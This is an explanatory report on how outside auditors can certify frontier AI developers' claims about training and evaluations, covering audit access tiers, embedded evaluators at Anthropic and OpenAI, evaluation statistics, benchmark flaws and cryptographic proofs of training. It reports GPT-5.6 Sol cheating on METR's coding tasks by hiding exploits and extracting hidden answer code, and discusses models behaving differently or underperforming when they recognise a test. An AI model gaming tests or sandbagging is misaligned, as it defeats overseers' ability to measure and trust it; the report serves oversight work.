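| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs and data; compute records; interviews across several teams | The company is not actively deceiving them, and the areas they sample are typical |
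| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine any decision and interview all relevant staff | Their monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, several independently chosen audit teams and inspections at short notice | The company may have ample resources and be trying hard to cheat |

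At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors may find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. An AAL-2 audit can catch a company that cherry-picks its evaluation results, but it can also miss a training run the company never mentioned. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, though not collusion between several parties or tampering with the monitoring. AAL-4 is strict enough that two rival countries might use it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

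The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, for example those that in the past year have built a system within three months of the state of the art. It doesn't say who should undergo the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, which were not feasible when it appeared in January 2026. It suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but calls both dates uncertain.

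Neither recommended level is enough to certify claim A in full. An AAL-1 auditor would receive the developer's statement about its training and could do little more than repeat it. An AAL-2 auditor could report finding no exposure in the logs it sampled, but claim A covers every run. A certifier needs something like AAL-3 access, at least to one model's reinforcement learning. This is a much smaller job than a full AAL-3 audit, because the certifier doesn't need to examine the company's security or its decisions about other products.

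A narrow audit risks what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. For example, an auditor might clear every run behind a company's flagship model without knowing that an internal research model wrote its fine-tuning examples. If a grader had read that internal model's chain of thought, the flagship would fail the draft criteria. The auditor therefore needs a list of the company's other models and what it used them for before choosing what to sample.

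### Cost, secrecy and feasibility

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit would cost around $1 million or more, and the two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. Even the lowest is about 46 times the $6,500 that Fairly Trained charges large companies for their first year. A frontier developer could easily pay $300,000, but a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model probably could not.

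Outside testing of a finished model can also delay its release. Apollo Research doesn't expect its proposed assessments to cause any delay, because outsiders can examine training while it is still going on. That seems optimistic for claim A, because an exposure on the last day of training would make the claim false, so the certifier could not finish checking until training ended.

Protecting a developer's secrets is harder. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as an improved algorithm. A developer can protect the first kind by keeping the auditor's work on the developer's own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. But an auditor can remember an algorithm, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement to protect it. Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in August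 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

One compromise is for the auditor to design the search and the developer to run it. Apollo suggests that the auditor send the developer instructions for an AI model that scans training data for signs of misconduct, and receive only the scores. This could suit claim A well, because a search for copied reasoning is simple and the certifier could take away only the number of matches and a few examples. But a dishonest developer could falsify the count, so the certifier would have to watch the search run and plant some known exposures to test whether it finds them.

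Apollo concedes that nobody has yet seen a model scheme in the wild, so it is unclear how to test for scheming correctly even with perfect access. Outsiders also need access to build expertise, but developers hesitate to give access to people without that expertise. Apollo proposes starting with old training runs, or with data from the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Claim A requires less of the auditor, who only has to establish what certain programs received.

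The volume of records may be the bigger obstacle. METR wants outside investigators of an incident to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports. Checking Claim A is less prone to such errors because ordinary text-matching software can do much of the reading.

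### METR inside Anthropic

Outside assessors had some access to frontier companies before late 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a single public report, which could include only the non-public information that the companies approved.

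On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

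Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the matter is important enough. Binding agreements cover the six evaluators, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work.

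An auditor could check most of claim A without knowing a model's architecture, because the claim is about what the graders read. But claim A is useful only if the model reasons in words. If a new design let a model carry some of its reasoning forward as numbers, neither the graders nor anyone monitoring the model would see that part. An auditor who could not examine the architecture might certify the claim without realizing that it had become much less useful.

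Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. If METR objects, readers would at least learn that the two disagreed, which most financial audits don't disclose.

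These terms are the most generous of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest tier's terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. A relying party who reads that outsiders have "evaluated" a Claude model should find out which tier those outsiders were in.

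According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, while banks cannot choose their regulators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This is a serious objection to any general verdict on Anthropic's safety, but six people might well be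 enough to check one claim about one model's training.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 divide the work among four organisations. Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. According to thezvi, six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, do not elicit subversion.
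3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Claim A bears directly on whether that reasoning would be detectable.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine relevant code and datasets, query intermediate checkpoints, and see the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning traces and rewards. OpenAI will also supply records of its interventions during training, much as Apollo proposed in July. Apollo could check much of claim A with this evidence, but the agreement limits access to particular claims, models and periods. If a grader had read the chain of thought of an earlier model outside those limits, Apollo might never see the evidence.

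OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from them, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes a finding. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

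The rule about conversations with staff is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a grader read the chain of thought for two days in March. If Apollo can't confirm this independently, perhaps from the logs, and OpenAI won't formally attest to it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused and how the refusal affects its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, though perhaps not what. The rule protects readers from gossip and honest misremembering, and an auditor should look for a record to confirm such a story anyway. But when the record no longer exists, the company effectively decides whether the public hears about the incident.

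METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within the limits of its agreed access, it can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, training episodes and monitoring records. It also plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring, but the two had not agreed on terms by November. Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are adequate. It expects to study in 2027 how the company uses the results in release decisions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

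Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that description seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessor that reports mainly to the developer gives relying parties little assurance.

### The dispute over employee-like access

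In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Many AI safety researchers say the November terms fall far short of that pledge. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

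Access to Slack would help auditors check claim A. An engineer who notices that a grader is receiving the wrong text will probably message colleagues long before anyone writes an incident report. An auditor who can search those messages has a good chance of finding the error, even if the team has since fixed and forgotten it.

OpenAI replies that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about what they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's post as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord, which set a lower bar than Altman's pledge.

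On the published terms, the critics are right about the pledge. Real employees don't need a list of approved colleagues, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a competitor could offer more. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out this footnote. But access to checkpoints, raw episodes and records of interventions is far more than outsiders usually get. OpenAI could also argue that this is a first agreement and later ones could offer more, though that defence will be much weaker if the next round has the same limits.

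### The dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. It also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

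The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Their joint letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It also says they coordinated their outside communication with board members and senior executives, as Engadget's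 *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a written policy that people around them routinely ignored. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about five weeks later, so the worst version of that fear did not come true.

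Whoever is right, interviews are now less useful to auditors. An engineer who knows about an exposed grader has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders, so the safest course is to say nothing. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers. For claim A, the certification agreement could name the subjects that any employee may discuss with the certifier, such as graders, their inputs and past errors. It could also bar the developer from punishing anyone for doing so, and let the certifier suspend the mark if the developer breaks this rule.

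## How auditors check that an evaluation was run properly

An auditor can check claim B by repeating the evaluation, since testing one checkpoint is a fairly small job. Repeating the work is rarely practical for claim A, because it would mean rerunning months of reinforcement learning to see what a grader received. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says that third-party assessments can confirm a developer's own evaluations and add methodological independence. So the auditor might read the developer's logs, run the same test again, or test the same ability in a different way.

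Which of these is enough depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 31% on a test about making nerve agents, and that the alarm threshold was 50%. A customer might take this to mean any of three things:

- The developer ran the test as described, and the model scored 31%.
- The test measures how much the model could help someone make a nerve agent.
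- The model is safe.

Claim B is only that the developer ran the test as described. An auditor can confirm that from the logs or by repeating the test. Repeating the test does not show that it measures the model's ability to help with nerve agents, because a flawed test will give much the same wrong result each time. Even a good test of that ability would not show that the model is safe, since the model might be dangerous in some other way.

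### What the certificate has to fix

A certificate for claim B has to fix six things, because a change to any of them can change the reported result.

| Item | What the certificate states | How the auditor confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The hash of the tested weights, and the software and settings that ran them | Computes the hash on the machine that runs the test and compares it with the released file's |
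| Safeguards | Which filters were off, and what the developer did about refusals trained into the weights | Reads the settings, sends requests that the filters normally block, and counts refusals in the logs |
| Tools and computing budget | Search, code execution, reasoning effort, and the time or text allowed for each attempt | Compares the settings with the logs and counts the attempts that ran out of time or text |
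| Attempts | How many the model had at each question, and how they combine into one score | Matches the attempts in the logs to the usage records of the test machines |
| Scoring rule | The answer key or grader, and the treatment of refusals, cheating and technical faults | Compares the rule with the copy deposited beforehand and rescores a sample by hand |
| Results reported | Every run of the test on this checkpoint, with the uncertainty in each score | Obtains a list of all runs, including abandoned ones, and checks it against the usage records |

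A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but the score also depends on how the model is run. A company that serves the model may compress the weights to save money, reduce the amount of text the model can take in, or format the conversation wrongly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, warns that such faults are hard to detect from overall scores. In a hazard test, they can make the model look less dangerous than it is. The guide suggests running a few questions first and investigating any large difference from published results.

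The grader can also introduce errors. If a second language model marks the answers, the International Network wants evaluators to check that model's marks against human judgements on a representative sample and to keep its logs. The certificate should also state the grader's version and instructions, since a stricter grader could lower a score from 55% to 45% without any change in the model being tested.

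Turning the safeguards off is also risky if the model can reach the internet. After test agents attacked outside systems in 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for lowered safeguards and internet access. Cutting off internet access also stops the model from looking up the answers. If the developer allows access, the certificate should disclose it.

An auditor who reruns the test should not expect exactly the same score. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and some variation remains even when the evaluator sets the randomness setting to zero. If a model had a 40% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, two properly conducted runs would differ by more than about 10 percentage points one time in 20. Real models get some questions right every time and others wrong every time, so the gap is usually smaller. The certifier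 should still decide in advance how large a difference would count against the developer.

### How much a clean result supports

Suppose the test asks whether the model ever gives usable instructions for a weapon, and it never does in *n* independent trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

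> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. To support a claim of "below 0.1%", the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a rate below 1% may not be reassuring for a popular product. If 50,000 people made similar requests, a failure rate just under 1% would mean almost 500 dangerous answers.

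The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. If a developer asks 30 questions ten times each and the model answers each question the same way every time, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30, and the bound is closer to 10%. The formula doesn't cover an attacker who keeps rewording a request until one version works.

Small omissions matter a great deal when the expected number of failures is close to zero. In 300 trials, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. A developer that dismissed that failure as a glitch could still advertise a rate "below 1%".

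### Selective reporting and registered plans

A developer can also run several versions of a test and report only the one whose result it prefers. The versions might differ in their wording, tools, grader or time limit. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any one version by luck. If the versions are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Similar versions tend to give similar results, so the real figure would often be lower, though still well above 10%.

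A company can report misleading results without intending to deceive anyone. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, describes a test planned for ten trials in the hectic weeks before a launch. Technical faults spoil three trials, everyone else is ready to release the model, and the company reports results over five. Someone has to choose which five of the seven valid trials to use, and if the model did something dangerous in two of the seven, the reported results could leave out both.

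The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they collect data. For claim B, the developer would give the certifier a dated plan that fixes the main version of the test, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and how technical faults will be handled. The chance of a misleading pass on that version stays at 10%, however many other versions the developer tries. The developer may also report results from the other versions, but not in place of the planned result. The International Network describes a stricter practice, in which evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model.

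Preregistration fails if the developer has already run all ten versions in secret and registers the one it knows the model will pass. The auditor can look for earlier runs in the usage records. The certifier can protect against this better by withholding the final questions until the developer has deposited the plan.

A rigid plan can also produce a misleadingly low score. A model may do badly because the instructions confuse it, so evaluators often need to try several prompts to find out what it can do. The International Network suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. It calls these proportions a rule of thumb. A 200-question test would leave 40 to 60 questions for the final score, making the margin of error about twice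 as wide as with all 200. A certifier with a small test may prefer to tune prompts on questions from another source.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

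METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts.

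| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is far outside the test's reliable range |

METR marks an attempt as a failure if the model steals the answer, because the model has not done the task. This may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes partly measures how good the model is at breaking tests.

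If a safety policy had set a threshold of 48 hours, the developer could truthfully have reported a score below it under one rule and above it under the other two. A certificate that gave the score without the rule would therefore be nearly useless. For a hazard test, METR's usual rule is also the lenient one, because it lowers the score of a model whose ability to exploit software may itself be dangerous. A scheme owner could require the developer to choose the main rule in advance but report the results under all three, along with the rate of detected cheating. The certificate should also refer to the exact instructions, since METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

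METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be sound, but a certifier should not present it as the result of the test.

### A correctly run test that was defective

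SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports and changes in open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the old code, and succeeds if its fix passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after three software engineers had independently reviewed each candidate problem. Developers then used it widely to show how well their models could program.

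In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests depended on details of the solution that the description didn't require. For example, one test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

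The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so it is little evidence about the other 362. But the 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Small gains near the top would therefore be poor evidence of better programming ability.

Some models could also solve flawed problems because their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, its chain of thought included a detail from the software's later release notes that was needed to pass the hidden tests. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the official fix. Every model OpenAI probed had been trained on at least some of the material.

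An auditor could have confirmed the checkpoint, settings and scoring rule for any of these results and found nothing wrong. In a hazard test, overly strict marking would lower the score and make a dangerous model look harmless, while leaked answers would raise it and make a weak model look more capable than it is.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Some of the tests passed incomplete fixes. The detailed review covered only the tasks that the filter had picked, so the rest may contain more defects.

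OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which tests people use, but it published several of the faulty SWE-bench Verified problems, so other engineers can check those. The harder problem for a certifier is that careful experts had already reviewed the set once. Before accepting a test for claim B, the scheme owner should have specialists read the questions, especially those that strong models fail, and submit correct answers in unusual forms to see whether the grader accepts them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures instead of only validating the company's. An auditor could then drop a bad test, if it does so before seeing the score.

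### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to act differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. It might be more careful than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Claim B could still be true, because the developer ran the test and the model got that score, but the score would be a poor guide to what the model can do when customers or criminals use it.

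There is some evidence that models respond differently depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the apparent user. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their chain of thought that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

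An auditor can remove obvious signs of a test, such as a file named "test", and search the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Suppose the model makes such remarks in 60 of 400 attempts, and succeeds in 12% of those compared with 34% of the others. The model may be holding back when it suspects a test, but the gap could also arise because harder questions look more like tests. The auditor should report both the rate of such remarks and the difference in success rates in the certificate. An auditor who finds no remarks can report that, but the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

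This check is more useful if claim A also holds, because no automated grader will have trained the model to keep such remarks out of its reasoning. Similarly, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, partly because OpenAI had not trained against the chain of thought. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

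Auditors can also watch the model in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Steinhardt objects that this does not reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is strong for claim B, because auditors shouldn't wait for a real customer to ask for a nerve agent. They could instead make some test questions look like ordinary requests and see whether the score changes.

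### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

Auditors usually ask for deeper access to a model, but more queries or more computing power may sometimes help them just as much. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the three in simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

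In one audit, auditors had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. For the larger auditors, additional queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the answer is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

In another experiment, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured how well the auditor could tell fake responses from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's final predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to internal layers added more.

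In the remaining audit, auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with 3,000 examples but no access to the models' internals scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, an auditor scored 0.92 using only 100 examples and 0.98 using 3,000. But these auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

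A score on a hazard test is also an average over outputs, so an auditor checking claim B would probably learn more from extra questions and computing time than from access to the model's internals. Extra queries may not help at all in confirming that the answers came from the released checkpoint, a task closer to catching a dishonest developer. It would be simpler to compute the checkpoint's hash and watch the developer run the test. Secure hardware might eventually monitor the run instead.

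These results are a rough guide at best. The first two audits used tiny models with five inputs each. The paper's contour plots also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which tends to make the results look better than they are. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other kinds of audit.

### Standards for evaluators

When Krywko wrote in September 2026, no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit existed, but several groups had published parts of one. Transluce's launch event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations that work in the public interest. The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets out minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1, dated 4 December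 2025. Operating conditions are separate from the quality of a test, so a certifier would need to check both.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its own guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These disclosures cover much of what claim B needs, and it is useful that a large developer accepts the need for them.

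Publishing a hazard test in full would be a mistake, since the questions could help someone build a weapon and future models might train on them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the Canadian paper also supports withholding sensitive details, such as chemical and biological datasets. For claim B, the certifier could publish the test's name, edition and scoring method, and keep the questions and raw answers where another accredited certifier could inspect them.

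The International Network's guide is the most practical of these documents for someone running a test, but it mostly describes what evaluators should do and record, without specifying which lapses should invalidate a result. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, how to test safeguards, or the special problems of testing AI agents. If the model in claim B can run code or use other tools over many steps, the scheme owner will have to write criteria for testing agents or borrow them from elsewhere.

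## How cryptography and secure hardware can support an attestation

Auditors checking claim A or claim B work mostly from records that the developer keeps, such as logs, grader inputs and checkpoints. A developer that knows an audit is coming could edit these records first. Cryptography can expose such edits, and it can let an outsider check part of a computation without repeating all of it or seeing the model's weights.

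### Commitments

A commitment fixes a record's contents without revealing them. The developer computes the record's cryptographic hash and, on a known date, publishes it or deposits it with the certifier. When the developer later hands over the record, the certifier computes the hash again and compares the two. To substitute a different record, the developer would need one with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make one.

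A hash can fail to hide a short record. If a settings file contained only the line "grader sees reasoning: no", a stranger could hash the "yes" and "no" versions and see which one matched the developer's hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it, then revealing the number along with the record.

A large training run produces far too many files for the developer to deposit a separate hash for each. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposed framework for verifying training, uses a Merkle tree for a run's checkpoints. The software hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To show later that one file was among a million, the developer reveals the file and about 20 hashes, and the certifier recomputes the path to the root.

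For claim A, the developer could deposit a root with the certifier every night for that day's code, settings, episodes, grader inputs and scores. Suppose an engineer discovers on Thursday that a grader has been reading chains of thought since Monday. The team could not rewrite Monday's logs without detection, because the certifier would have held their root since Monday night. If the developer deposited a single root at the end of the run, it would have had months to alter the logs.

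A developer can also commit to false records, for example by keeping two sets of logs and depositing hashes only for the falsified set. The certifier therefore needs a way to test whether the committed records could have produced the released model.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a test. They mainly wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove that it had done the training. While training, the developer stores four kinds of information:

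- the model's weights at regular intervals
- a list of which examples the model saw at each step, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples
- hashes of those examples
- the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights

The developer encrypts the model's training history, including its checkpoints, so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes or timestamps it. Most developers already save checkpoints in case of a crash, so the extra work during training is small.

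The verifier first examines the starting weights. If the developer claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test compares the weights with the distribution the developer declared. The test is sensitive to training. It rejected the weights of one of the researchers' image classifiers after an average of seven training steps, and those of a larger one after a single step. If the developer started from an existing model instead, that model needs its own proof. A certifier would want the same rule for claim A, because the draft criteria cover the earlier models that a released model descends from.

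Next, the verifier finds the intervals in which the weights changed most. It loads the checkpoint at the start of one of these intervals, reruns the recorded steps on the recorded examples, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues chose these intervals because a forger who skips some of the training usually has to change the weights by a large amount in at least one interval.

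The two sets of weights will rarely match exactly, even if everyone is honest. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU, the type of chip that companies use for most AI training, splits long sums among thousands of parallel processing units, and different models of GPU split them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same calculation produces 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another.

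These differences build up over a run. Jia and colleagues measured them as a share of the distance between two models that started from different random weights and trained separately. For the smaller classifier, the difference was about 0.1% after repeating one step and about 96% after repeating all 78,000, so an honest repeat of the full run ended nearly as far from the original model as a separately trained one. Software settings meant to make training repeatable reduced the full-run difference to about 57%, but they slowed training and made the model less accurate.

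The verifier therefore checks short stretches and accepts a result within a set tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers fail, but a loose one can let small undisclosed changes to the weights pass.

Other researchers later found ways to attack the original scheme. The scheme also assumes that a cheater wants to spend less than honest training would cost. But a frontier developer hiding a forbidden grader might be willing to pay for a second training run if that would produce a convincing false history.

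### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to stop developers willing to spend that much to cheat. In their scheme, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, the code, the settings and a series of weight checkpoints. The verifier then tests whether that data produced those weights.

To forge a transcript, a developer might pick starting weights suspiciously close to the finished model, or craft examples that push the weights in a convenient direction. Choi and colleagues block both methods by deriving the run's random seed from the data. A seed is a number from which software generates everything that looks random in a run, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. They compute it as:

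> seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

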